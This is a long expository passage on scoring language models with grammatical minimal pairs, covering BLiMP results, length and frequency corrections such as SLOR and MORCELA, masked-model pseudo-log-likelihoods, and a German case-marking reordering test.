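BLiMP let researchers compare the methods on the same sentences. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 areas of grammar, and its vocabulary of over 3,000 items is much larger than Marvin and Linzen's. Warstadt and colleagues sampled five pairs from each set and kept the set only if most of the people they asked agreed with the intended answer on at least four of them. They dropped two sets, not counted in the 67, that failed this check.

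The main test by Warstadt and colleagues used whole-sentence scores. A 5-gram model chose the acceptable sentence in 61.2% of pairs, an LSTM in 69.8%, Transformer-XL in 69.6% and GPT-2 in 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people. These are the corrected figures, as the researchers announced in 2021 that the journal version had misreported some results. Transformer-XL is a transformer trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, roughly as much as the LSTM. GPT-2 was trained on about a hundred times as much text, which may explain its lead.

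Warstadt and colleagues then rescored the suitable sets with one-prefix and two-prefix word probes. The three methods gave similar accuracies when averaged over many sets, and the researchers concluded that whole-sentence scores were sufficient for BLiMP. But the results differed in particular areas. Transformer-XL did much worse with whole sentences than with word probes on subject-verb agreement, on agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, and on binding, the rules for what a pronoun such as "himself" can refer to. The probabilities of later words often outweighed a correct preference at the critical word. GPT-2 did better on binding with whole-sentence scores, so later words can also help.

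The earlier example with "The cats are numerous" illustrates this: the model prefers the wrong verb, but "numerous" reverses the result. Since the two sentences share their opening, the difference between their scores is

[log P(are | The cats) − log P(is | The cats)] + [log P(numerous | The cats are) − log P(numerous | The cats is)]

A word probe measures only the first bracket. If the second is larger and has the opposite sign, the two methods give opposite answers.

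A model that assigns a low probability to "numerous" after "The cats is" may have learned something about number, since "numerous" normally describes a plural subject. This evidence should count if the question is whether the model gives the acceptable sentence as a whole a higher probability. But if the question is whether the model will write "are" after "The cats", the total probability is misleading, because this model would write "is" more often.

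The general agreement between the methods is less reassuring for word order than it may seem, because they can be compared only where a word probe works. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) count 40 of the 67 sets as having a marked word at which the sentences diverge in grammaticality. The other 27 have no second measurement against which to check the whole-sentence score.

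### Reordered sentences in BLiMP

Nearly all of Marvin and Linzen's pairs replace one word with another. The exception is the set about security guards, where only "no" and "the" change places. Marvin and Linzen did not set out to study word order, but later researchers adopted the whole-sentence comparison for that purpose, because two sentences that differ only in word order have the same vocabulary and length without further matching.

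Of the 67 sets in BLiMP, 14 are reorderings, judging by the example that Warstadt and colleagues print for each set. This count includes one set in which the punctuation also changes. Six of the 14 suit a word probe, because the violation becomes clear at one word. The other eight suit neither prefix method. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by GPT-2 and by individual people for seven of those eight.

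| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 82 | 99 |
| Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure? | Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory? | 88 | 91 |
| Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy? | Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing? | 91 | 94 |
| Who hadn't some driver who would fire Jennifer's colleague embarrassed? | The same, but with "Jennifer's colleague embarrassed" straight after "hadn't" | 72 | 80 |
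| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed. | Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain. | 35 | 61 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | It's herself who criticized Karen. | 37 | 78 |
| Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several. | The same, but with "big" moved to the end | 88 | 92 |

The eighth set has pairs such as "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" and "There is each book disturbing Margaret".

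Most of the questions in the table test islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Elizabeth and Gregory" is one example. English speakers can ask "Who will Elizabeth cure?" but not "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" Islands were the hardest area for the models in 2020. GPT-2 averaged 70.6% on them, compared with 84.9% for people.

GPT-2's scores in the table range from 35% to 91%, so using the same words in both sentences does not by itself make a test easy or fair. One of the lowest scores is for the set that includes "It's herself who Karen criticized". The unacceptable version, "It's herself who criticized Karen", has the more familiar order of verb and object, which may outweigh the misuse of "herself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), five small models averaged only 55.4% on this set, compared with 94.1% on simple agreement between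 words like "this" and their nouns. The same paper excluded six BLiMP pairs because their two sentences are identical and therefore have the same probability, so no model can pass them.

The clearest case of an outside influence on whole-sentence probability is a pair that differs in word order, which a single-word test can also handle. "Ever" is acceptable in the question "Should Monica ever grin?" but not in the statement "Monica should ever grin". People chose the question 98% of the time, but the 5-gram model did so in 1% of pairs, the LSTM in 2% and Transformer-XL in 1%. These three models had learned from newspapers or Wikipedia, where questions are rare, so they probably gave a sentence that opens with "Should" and ends with a question mark such a low probability that the effect of "ever" could not make up the difference. They were not choosing at random, but favoured statements so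 strongly that the test could hardly measure what they had learned about "ever". GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, chose the question in 67% of pairs.

A model can also score high because of a fixed preference for one word. In one BLiMP set, the acceptable sentence contains "that", as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", and the unacceptable one has "who" in its place. The 5-gram model scored 83% on this set and the LSTM 97%. In a companion set, the sentence with "who" is acceptable, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like", and the version with "that" is not. Here the 5-gram model scored 18% and the LSTM 43%. The 5-gram model's two scores add up to about 100%, as they would if it preferred "that" in most sentences of either type. A researcher who looked only at the first set would credit it with knowledge of gaps. Warstadt and colleagues therefore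 advise against drawing conclusions about a rule from a single set.

### Criticism of templated pairs

Even a model with no such bias could pass many of these tests without using grammatical structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that templates produce many sentences but little variety. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the verb comes directly after its subject. The other two put a distracting noun between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass all six by matching the verb to the first noun, even though this is not the rule in English.

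To test how well such shortcuts work, they wrote a simple rule for each set in BLiMP. The rules use only word order or the presence of a particular word or ending. On average, the rules picked the acceptable sentence in 84.35% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-2 did, and they made no errors on 14 of the 67 sets. On Zorro, a similar test with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, the rules reached 93.97%. For one Zorro set, the rule is to pick the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

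The rules show that a high score is compatible with more than one explanation. They do not show that language models work this way, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that they do. People who already knew the right answers wrote a separate rule for each set. A language model learns from ordinary text and has no access to the templates, and the 5-gram model, which does rely on nearby words, reached only 61.2%. To find out whether a model is using a shortcut or the grammatical rule, a researcher needs sentences on which the two give different answers.

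Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that implausibility may interact with the grammatical difference between the two sentences instead of cancelling out, as Warstadt and colleagues had assumed. They cite Sprouse and colleagues, who found that implausibility can affect people's judgments even in a forced choice.

As an alternative, they recommend sentences that linguists wrote by hand for a textbook and for articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*. The collection has 519 sentence types, with eight examples of each, and yields 2,391 minimal pairs. People have rated the sentences both on a scale and in pairs. All the models they tested were further below human accuracy on these pairs than on BLiMP. A simple model that predicts each word from the two before it did about as well as several small neural models after its scores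 were corrected for length and word frequency.

The eight examples of each type have the same structure but different words, so they can be used to measure how much the words matter. After putting all scores on a common scale, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that human ratings varied within a type by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the neural models. Some of this excess is expected, because a rare noun lowers a sentence's probability without making it less acceptable. Low variation is also not a sign of grammatical knowledge, since the simple model came closest to people on this measure, at 0.33 with its uncorrected scores.

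Hand-made pairs have drawbacks too. The collection is much smaller than BLiMP, and its sentences are not labelled by area of grammar, so it is harder to find out which areas a model gets wrong.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

BLiMP has remained the standard English test of this type, and results have improved considerably since GPT-2. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025, 25 of which supplied BLiMP scores. The best transformer equalled or exceeded individual people in 7 of the 11 areas compared. Typical models did less well, with median accuracy above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, islands, negative polarity items and several other areas in which grammar and meaning interact.

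Those medians include many small and old models. Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher, and a model that did well in one area usually did well in the others. The best complete set of results came from RoBERTa-large, a masked model from 2019. Researchers have to use a substitute for sentence probability with masked models. Graichen and colleagues also warn that a BLiMP average gives equal weight to tests of very different difficulty.

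Li and Kim tested 25 left-to-right models with openly available weights, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All of them performed above chance on BLiMP when tested by whole-sentence probability. The method needs the probability of every token in a sentence, so researchers cannot apply it to commercial chatbots whose developers keep these probabilities private. Published BLiMP scores therefore do not fully show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

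Researchers have built similar tests for other languages, and some have moved away from templates. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) takes its 1,761 pairs of Quebec French sentences from an official usage guide, with judgments from twelve people. Among 77 open models, larger ones were more accurate, though the gains shrank as size increased. Training a model to follow instructions sometimes made its scores worse. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) combines hand-made and partly automatic pairs for 50 grammatical phenomena in Romanian. Models trained on Romanian had high accuracy overall but had difficulty with binding and with moving phrases out of their usual position, where a test most often has to compare different word orders.

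## Correcting sentence scores for length, word frequency and model type

*BLiMP-RO* compares its Romanian sentences by SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which adjusts the summed log probability for length and for rare words. Every extra token lowers the sum. A rare word also lowers it, because it seldom comes next in the training text and so has a high surprisal in almost any context. "The ocelots annoy Tim" is as good a sentence as "The cats annoy Tim", but its sum is likely to be lower because people write about ocelots far less often.

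### The corrected scores

The corrections need two more quantities. One is n, the number of tokens in the sentence. The other is the unigram probability of a word, which is its share of all the words in a large body of text, whatever the context. If log P(s) is the whole-sentence score and log Pᵤ(s) is the sum of the log unigram probabilities, then

Mean log probability = log P(s) ÷ n

Unigram-corrected score = log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)

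SLOR = [log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)] ÷ n

Pauls and Klein devised SLOR in 2012 for a different task. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2017) applied it to acceptability. The invented figures below, given in bits, show what each correction does. They exclude the end-of-sentence marker.

| Sentence | log P | log Pᵤ | Mean | Unigram-corrected | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
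| The cats annoy Tim | −37 | −53 | −9.25 | 16 | 4 |
| The ocelots annoy Tim | −45 | −61 | −11.25 | 16 | 4 |
| The cats annoy Tim again | −46 | −66 | −9.2 | 20 | 4 |

The mean is almost the same for the first and third sentences but still penalises the ocelot sentence. The unigram-corrected score removes that penalty but rises with sentence length. SLOR is the same for all three because of the assumption that a word 8 bits rarer in general is also exactly 8 bits less probable in its context.

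SLOR also has a more intuitive reading. By the chain rule, it equals

SLOR = (1/n) Σ log [P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ÷ Pᵤ(wᵢ)]

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between a word's probability after the preceding words and its probability in general. This is the pointwise mutual information between the word and its context, and SLOR is its average over the sentence. A SLOR of 4 bits means that the context typically makes each word 16 times more probable. If "annoys" has a surprisal of 17 bits after "The cats" and 19 bits in general, its term is 2 bits, compared with 7 for "annoy". The SLOR of "The cats annoys Tim" therefore drops to 2.75 bits.

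The assumption behind the ocelots often fails. After "The zookeeper fed the spotted", a good model might find "ocelots" quite probable, and subtracting its full unigram log probability would then reward the sentence for containing a rare word. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) therefore let human ratings determine the size of the correction. Their score, MORCELA, comes from *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*:

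MORCELA = [log P(s) − β log Pᵤ(s) + γ] ÷ n

In MORCELA, the researcher chooses the values of β and γ that best predict people's ratings. β sets how much of the word-frequency effect to remove, and γ adjusts the effect of length, because γ counts for less in longer sentences. With β = 1 and γ = 0, MORCELA is the same as SLOR.

*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) introduces ZhoBLiMP, which has about 35,000 Chinese pairs in 118 sets, and proposes a score for pairs whose sentences differ in length. Such differences arise with the *ba* construction, for example, which puts the object before the verb and adds the word *ba*. The score divides the log probability by a quantity that grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

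Dividing a sentence's summed log probability by the square root of its token count is a compromise between the biases of the sum and the mean, and removes neither completely. Suppose a sentence has five tokens and a total surprisal of 40 bits, and a sixth token is added. The summed score falls whatever the token is. The mean falls only if the token has more than 8 bits of surprisal, so it rewards any token that is easier to predict than the sentence's average. The square-root score falls if the token has more than about 3.8 bits.

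### How well the scores match human ratings

Lau, Clark and Lappin compared several whole-sentence scores with ratings from ordinary speakers, and SLOR predicted the ratings best. Their best model was a small neural network trained on English Wikipedia. On Wikipedia sentences that had been machine-translated into another language and back, the model's SLOR scores explained 32% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of about 0.57.

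A newer model did not do much better on a different set of sentences. Lu, Merchan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?*, collected ratings from earlier experiments on 19 types of sentence, ranging from "Julia will perform the surgery tomorrow morning" to scrambled strings. SLOR from the smallest GPT-2 explained 30% of the variation in these ratings. They did not compare SLOR with an uncorrected score, so the result does not show how much the correction helped.

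Lu and colleagues also tested whether SLOR changes as human ratings do. People rate some bad sentences higher after reading many similar ones, an effect called satiation. The effect is weaker for island violations like "Who does the king believe the claim that the prince envied?" than for two other kinds. To imitate repeated exposure, they trained GPT-2 further on 45 sentences from the human experiment, 15 of which violated an island.

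SLOR rose almost threefold for all three kinds of violation, but it did not rise least for the kind that people resist most. Many of those sentences shared the phrase "believe the claim that", so the researchers repeated the test with more varied wording. SLOR then rose only about twofold, but the order stayed the same. In a further test, training on ordinary yes-or-no questions raised the SLOR of island violations about as much as training on a different kind of island violation did. In people, the ordinary questions had the weakest effect. SLOR can therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with what makes people more tolerant.

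Part of the mismatch may come from the size of the correction. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues count sentence length among the non-linguistic factors in acceptability, so a score that removes every effect of length may remove something people respond to. In tests on two families of models, Pythia and OPT, Tjuatja and colleagues found that MORCELA matched human ratings better than SLOR, which corrected too strongly for both length and word frequency. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they predict rare words better from context, but every model still needed some. One drawback of MORCELA is that researchers need human ratings to fit β and γ before they can use the score.

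### Why the corrections cannot choose between two orders of the same words

All these scores fit one formula:

C(s) = [log P(s) − β log Pᵤ(s) + γ] ÷ n^α

The formula gives the plain sum when α, β and γ are all zero, the mean when α is 1 and the others are zero, and SLOR when α and β are 1 and γ is zero. MORCELA sets α to 1 and fits β and γ. Dividing by the square root of n corresponds to α = 0.5.

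Now let s and s′ be a pure reordering, so that they contain exactly the same tokens. They then have the same n. They also have the same unigram total, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. When one corrected score is subtracted from the other, the unigram terms and γ cancel:

C(s) − C(s′) = [log P(s) − log P(s′)] ÷ n^α

The divisor is positive, so the correction doesn't change the sign of the difference. The sentence with the higher summed log probability also has the higher mean log probability, SLOR and MORCELA score, whatever values of β and γ the researcher chose.

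In the invented figures for "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?", the acceptable sentence scored 6 bits higher. Both sentences have the same six tokens, counting the question mark, so its SLOR is higher by 1 bit per token. The choice of score cannot change accuracy on pairs with the same tokens, so BLiMP-RO's use of SLOR makes no difference to its word-order pairs of this kind.

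Dividing by n does change the size of the difference, because a 6-bit difference shrinks more in a long sentence than in a short one. This matters if a researcher averages the differences over many pairs or compares them with the strength of people's preferences.

### When a change of order also changes the tokens

The proof requires both sentences to have the same tokens, but many changes of word order also change the tokens. For example, "Anna gave Tom a book" can be reworded as "Anna gave a book to Tom", which adds the word "to". Suppose the first version has a total surprisal of 40 bits and the second 42, and their unigram totals are 60 and 65 bits.

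| Score | Anna gave Tom a book | Anna gave a book to Tom | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | −40 | −42 | without "to" |
| Mean log probability | −8 | −7 | with "to" |
| Divided by the square root of n | −17.9 | −17.1 | with "to" |
| Unigram-corrected | 20 | 23 | with "to" |
| SLOR | 4 | 3.83 | without "to" |

The scores rank the sentences differently, although they all use the same probabilities. "To" is easy to predict here, so it raises the mean. But "to" is common everywhere, so the context makes it only 8 times more probable, which is below the sentence's average and lowers SLOR. Similar problems arise when one version adds "of", as in "the king's daughter" and "the daughter of the king". Researchers who study such alternations should report more than one score, or at least check that their conclusion does not depend on which score they use.

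Case marking can change the tokens without changing the length. In German, "Die Frau sieht den Mann" means "The woman sees the man". Swapping the roles gives "Der Mann sieht die Frau", where "den" becomes "der" because the man is now the subject. Taking the mean still cannot change which sentence scores higher, since both have five words, but SLOR can if "der" and "den" differ in frequency.

Capital letters cause a less obvious difference, because most tokenisers treat the capitalised form of a word as a different token. One set of reorderings in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) includes the pair "A supergirl imagines some widower deceives himself" and "Some widower imagines a supergirl deceives himself". The words are the same, but the first sentence contains "A" and "some" and the second contains "Some" and "a".

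Many tokenisers attach the preceding space to a word, so the same word can have a different token at the start of a text than later on. A rare noun may also split into a different number of tokens in the two positions. The simplest remedy is to begin both of the sentences being compared with the same word, such as "Apparently", so that none of the words that change places comes first. Counting words instead of tokens, as Lu and colleagues do, at least keeps the length equal.

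The corrections also matter when a researcher pools scores from unrelated sentences, as in the comparisons with human ratings. "The cats annoy Tim" is then compared with sentences of any length on any topic. Hu and colleagues predict that the probabilities of acceptable and unacceptable sentences will overlap heavily when the sentences are not paired.

### Length effects in tests of 2026

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) show how much the choice of score can matter. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested each with summed and averaged log probability. One test had 100 English pairs with negative polarity items, such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". The acceptable sentence is longer because it contains "not".

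They also trained a second version of each model on text from which they had removed sentences with correctly used polarity items. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training tokens | Full text, summed | Full text, averaged | Filtered text, summed | Filtered text, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34 | 81 | 18 | 75 |
| 130 million | 41 | 83 | 26 | 82 |
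| 1.3 billion | 73 | 95 | 46 | 87 |
| 5.6 billion | 86 | 99 | 54 | 91 |

With averaged scores, even the smallest model trained on filtered text chose correctly in 75% of pairs. It had little opportunity to learn the rule, so its success probably comes from the extra word. The summed score has the opposite bias and puts the same model far below chance, so neither score fairly measures what the model has learned about polarity items. For models trained on full text, the gap between the two scores narrows from 47 points to 13 as the training text grows, presumably because the larger models give the acceptable sentence a bigger advantage, which length outweighs less often.

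Words of equal length can also have different numbers of tokens. The tokeniser that Sindlinger and colleagues used splits "himself" into two tokens but leaves the other reflexive pronouns whole. Sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" therefore differ in token count for a reason unrelated to English grammar. The largest model chose correctly in 75.0% of such pairs with summed scores and 62.1% with averaged scores. OpenAI's own small GPT-2 scored 67.3% with both methods.

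Averaging reduces the penalty for a split word if its second part is easy to predict from the first. It can therefore favour "himself" whether or not "himself" is correct. The same tokeniser splits "only" but not "even", which affects pairs that test whether "only" can license a polarity item. Summing and averaging gave identical accuracies for every model on the island pairs and on the pairs with "there", such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", as the formula predicts when both sentences have the same number of tokens.

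In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in stronger models. BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs of sentences with polarity items in 33 languages. Most come from treebanks, so the acceptable sentence is usually one that somebody wrote. To make the unacceptable version, a program usually altered the licenser, the word or ending that makes the polarity item acceptable. Sometimes it dropped the word, which shortened the sentence, turning "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" into "It suddenly did seem to matter anymore". Sometimes it replaced the word with another, which kept the length the same, turning "I had hardly ever spoken to him before" into "I had easily ever spoken to him before".

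In the seven languages with both dropped and swapped pairs, twelve multilingual models averaged 90.8% on the dropped pairs and 93.1% on the swapped ones, while simple 5-gram models scored 60.0% and 71.6%. Güven and colleagues expected the dropped pairs to be easier if length were driving the results. This is reasonable for perplexity, the measure they name, because it averages over the sentence and tends to favour the longer, acceptable version. With a summed score, the dropped pairs should instead be harder.

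They conclude that the difference in length does not distort the results for transformers. The small gap supports this conclusion, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. A swapped word such as "easily" can also make a sentence odd in meaning, which may make the swapped pairs easier for the models.

The way a tokeniser cuts words can also affect what a model learns. Turkish marks negation with a suffix in the middle of the verb, as in *duymadı*, "did not hear". The same syllable turns a verb into a noun in *duymayı*, "hearing". A small Turkish model whose tokeniser gives both words the same first token, *duyma*, scored 62.7% on BLiMPPI. Another model's tokeniser joins the suffix to the ending that follows, so the two uses get different tokens. That model scored 75.5% after training on less text. Güven and colleagues offer the difference in tokenisation as a hypothesis for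 the gap, since the models differ in other ways too.

### Rare words in both sentences

Word frequency has a large effect on sentence scores but a much smaller one on comparisons within pairs. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets three times, once each with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, using 1,000 pairs per set each time. From the most common words to the rarest, the mean log probability of the acceptable sentences fell by 2.58 per word, averaged over seven models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

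| Version | Median frequency per million words | Word combinations absent from a large corpus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 18 | 9.3% | 79.7% |
| Common words | 11 | 17.7% | 77.5% |
| Rare words | 0.7 | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very rare words | 0.07 | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The third column covers combinations such as a verb and its object. In the hardest version, most such combinations were probably new to the models, but they did almost as well as with common words. This is good evidence that they do not pass BLiMP merely by recognising familiar phrases. The original and the common-word version both use frequent vocabulary, and the drop between them comes mostly from a few sets that changed when White and Arase regenerated the sentences.

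Losses were larger than the averages in tests that depend on knowledge of a particular word. Accuracy on one set of passives fell by 14.1 points. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally does not. But accuracy rose by 9.1 points on agreement across a relative clause, possibly because common nouns that can also be verbs had made some of the easier-looking sentences ambiguous.

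The set with the supergirl and the widower fell by 9.9 points, although its pairs are reorderings. One example with very rare words is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", which requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. The rarity of "bhikkhuni" lowers the probability of both orders, and SLOR would correct both by the same amount, apart from the effect of capitals. It cannot make up for a model not knowing that the word refers to a woman. Word frequency can therefore affect which order scores higher in a way that a frequency correction cannot fix.

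Some of the drop in model accuracy with rarer words comes from the test items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 sets, including eight that White and Arase had chosen because the models showed this drop on them. On those eight, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share of "cannot decide" answers doubled to 32.5%. With the very rare words, the speakers cited unknown words in more than half of those answers.

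### Sentence scores for masked models

For masked models, the usual substitute for a sentence's probability is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes for models such as BERT. To score "The cats annoy Tim", the researcher makes four copies of the sentence and hides a different word in each: "___ cats annoy Tim", "The ___ annoy Tim", "The cats ___ Tim" and "The cats annoy ___". The model gives the probability of the hidden word in each copy, and the researcher adds up the four log probabilities:

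PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other tokens in s)

Multiplying a masked model's probabilities for each token resembles the chain rule, but each token now depends on the words after it as well as those before it. Consider an artificial language with only two sentences, "Hong Kong" with a probability of 0.9 and "Las Vegas" with 0.1. By the chain rule, the probability of "Hong Kong" is 0.9 × 1, since "Kong" always follows "Hong". A perfect masked model would fill "___ Kong" with "Hong" and "Hong ___" with "Kong", each with a probability of 1, so the product is 1. The product for "Las Vegas" is also 1. The two products add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of the two sentences. They also don't show that "Hong Kong" is nine times as common as "Las Vegas".

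Poor training therefore does not cause the problem. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) makes the same point about masked models in general. It gives a method for calculating the exact probability of each hidden word in artificial languages whose true probabilities are known. Even the logs of these exact values add up to a pseudo-log-likelihood, not the log probability of the sentence.

Pseudo-log-likelihoods can still be useful for choosing among candidate sentences that another system has produced. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, those from BERT worked at least as well as GPT-2's scores for this task.

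Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that a rare word can look very probable when it is split into several tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits "ocelots" into "oce", "lot" and "s". When the researcher hides only "oce", the model can predict it from "lot" and "s", because few words end that way. Each token makes the others easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova solve this by hiding the target token together with all later tokens of the same word. They also tested a stricter version that hides the whole word every time.

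| Target token | Hide only the target | Hide the target and the rest of the word after it | Hide the complete word |
|---|---|---|---|
| oce | 3 bits | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| lot | 1 bit | 2 bits | 12 bits |
| s | 1 bit | 1 bit | 6 bits |
| Total for "ocelots" | 5 bits | 17 bits | 32 bits |

The original method makes "ocelots" seem easier to predict than many common words. The strict version hides too much, so the model has to predict "lot" without knowing that the word begins with "oce". Kauf and Ivanova's version applies the chain rule inside the word while keeping the words on both sides visible. In their tests, it outperformed both alternatives and agreed better with scores from left-to-right models. The total is still not a sentence probability, because each word's score depends on the words on both sides.

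The choice of method changed results even on BLiMP, where the two sentences in a pair are closely matched, and it can also change which of two word orders scores higher. The proof about length and frequency corrections still holds for a pseudo-log-likelihood, because both orders have the same tokens. But Kauf and Ivanova's method changes the probabilities themselves. If "ocelots" moves to a place where it doesn't belong, the original method may barely lower the score, since the visible parts of the word still identify the hidden one. Kauf and Ivanova's method hides the complete word at the first step, so the model has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and a bad position can then lower the score.

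## German clauses whose arguments change places

English speakers work out who sent what to whom largely from word order. In German, the form of the article carries much of this information, so noun phrases can change places without changing the meaning. Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Modeling German Verb Argument Structures*, used this freedom to test whether a language model keeps track of a verb's arguments, the noun phrases the verb requires. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences because, when arguments are reordered, word probes are "less apt to capture such changes".

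### Case marking and free order

The case of a German noun phrase shows its role. The subject is in the nominative, the direct object in the accusative and the indirect object, usually whoever receives something, in the dative. With a singular masculine noun, "the" is *der* in the nominative, *den* in the accusative and *dem* in the dative. This sentence has one of each and means "We know that the soldier sent the officer the letter":

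| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Wir wissen, dass | der Soldat | dem Offizier | den Brief | geschickt hat |
| Word for word | we know that | the soldier | the officer | the letter | sent has |
| Case | | nominative | dative | accusative | |

In "dass dem Offizier der Soldat den Brief geschickt hat", the officer comes first but the soldier is still the sender. Making the officer the sender requires changing the cases, as in "dass der Offizier dem Soldaten den Brief geschickt hat". *Soldat* becomes *Soldaten* here because it belongs to a group of nouns that add *-en* outside the nominative.

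The test uses subordinate clauses because their verb comes last, which leaves the three noun phrases side by side. According to *A Processing Model for Free Word Order Languages* (Rambow and Joshi, 1994), German syntax allows these phrases in any order as long as the verb stays at the end. The nouns are all masculine because feminine, neuter and plural noun phrases look the same in the nominative and the accusative. An experiment with German speakers in *Evaluating Competition-based Models of Word Order* (Keller, 2000) also used subordinate clauses with only masculine nouns.

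A verb like *schicken*, "send", needs three different cases, so the clause is ungrammatical if two of its noun phrases share one. But the place where a reader can first detect the mistake varies:

| Clause after "Wir wissen, dass" | Doubled case | Where it goes wrong | A correct clause that was still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| der Soldat der Offizier den Brief geschickt hat | nominative | *den Brief* | "der Soldat der Offizier ist" (the soldier is the officer) |
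| der Soldat den Brief der Offizier geschickt hat | nominative | *Offizier* | one with "den Brief der Armee" (the army's letter) |
| der Soldat den Offizier den Brief geschickt hat | accusative | *geschickt* | one with *lehren* (teach), which takes two accusatives |

No single position would therefore work as the critical word for all the orders. Testing the first word that differs between a good and a bad clause would not help either, because both versions may be fine at that point, as with "Which bikes" and "Which is".

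### 7,200 sentences from 50 templates

Rochereau and colleagues started from 50 sentences of this type, which they call templates. In one, a minister announces a bill to the Senate. They put the three noun phrases of each template in all six orders and assigned the three cases to the nouns in all six ways, which gives 36 acceptable sentences per template. Many of these are absurd, such as those in which the bill announces the minister to the Senate.

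Each unacceptable sentence uses one case twice and leaves out another. Each template yields 36 sentences with a doubled nominative, 36 with a doubled accusative and 36 with a doubled dative. Including the acceptable sentences, there are 144 per template and 7,200 in all. Every sentence has eleven words, so length in words cannot affect the comparison.

Some ambiguity remains even with singular masculine nouns. *Den Soldaten* can be the accusative singular or the dative plural, so "dass der Offizier den Brief den Soldaten geschickt hat" is grammatical if it means that the officer sent the letter to several soldiers. In a template with *Soldat*, 12 of the 108 supposed violations have such a grammatical reading. Nouns like *Offizier* and *Minister* do not cause this problem, because their dative plural has a different ending from their accusative singular.

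The researchers recruited German speakers online, gave them a short grammar test and asked them to rate sentences from 1 to 10 for grammaticality. The instructions explained that a grammatical sentence need not make sense, and gave a German translation of Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example. Each sentence received three ratings. Participants saw one sentence at a time because a model also scores each sentence of a pair without access to the other. This makes the task harder than the forced choice Marvin and Linzen used.

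The main model was an LSTM trained on 819 million words of German Wikipedia. The researchers compared it with n-gram models that count single words or pairs of words. They also tested the masked model BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, scoring both by pseudo-log-likelihood.

### Measuring success with AUC

The results are given as AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores above a randomly chosen unacceptable one:

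AUC = comparisons in which the acceptable sentence scores higher ÷ all comparisons

A tie counts as half a win. An AUC of 1 means the acceptable sentences always score higher, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the unacceptable sentences usually score higher. AUC depends only on which sentence scores higher, so it can be used for both human ratings and log probabilities, even though their scales differ.

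Rochereau and colleagues calculated it over minimal variation sets. Each set contains one acceptable sentence and the six violations made by giving one of its three nouns the case of another. The scores below are invented.

| Clause | Doubled case | Log probability (bits) | Does the acceptable clause score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| der Soldat dem Offizier den Brief | none | −70 | |
| der Soldat der Offizier den Brief | nominative | −69 | no |
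| der Soldat dem Offizier der Brief | nominative | −68 | no |
| den Soldaten dem Offizier den Brief | accusative | −78 | yes |
| der Soldat den Offizier den Brief | accusative | −72 | yes |
| dem Soldaten dem Offizier den Brief | dative | −80 | yes |
| der Soldat dem Offizier dem Brief | dative | −75 | yes |

The acceptable clause scores higher than four of its six violations, so its AUC is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The AUC is 0 for violations that double the nominative and 1 for those that double the accusative or the dative, so a reasonable average can hide complete failure on one kind of violation.

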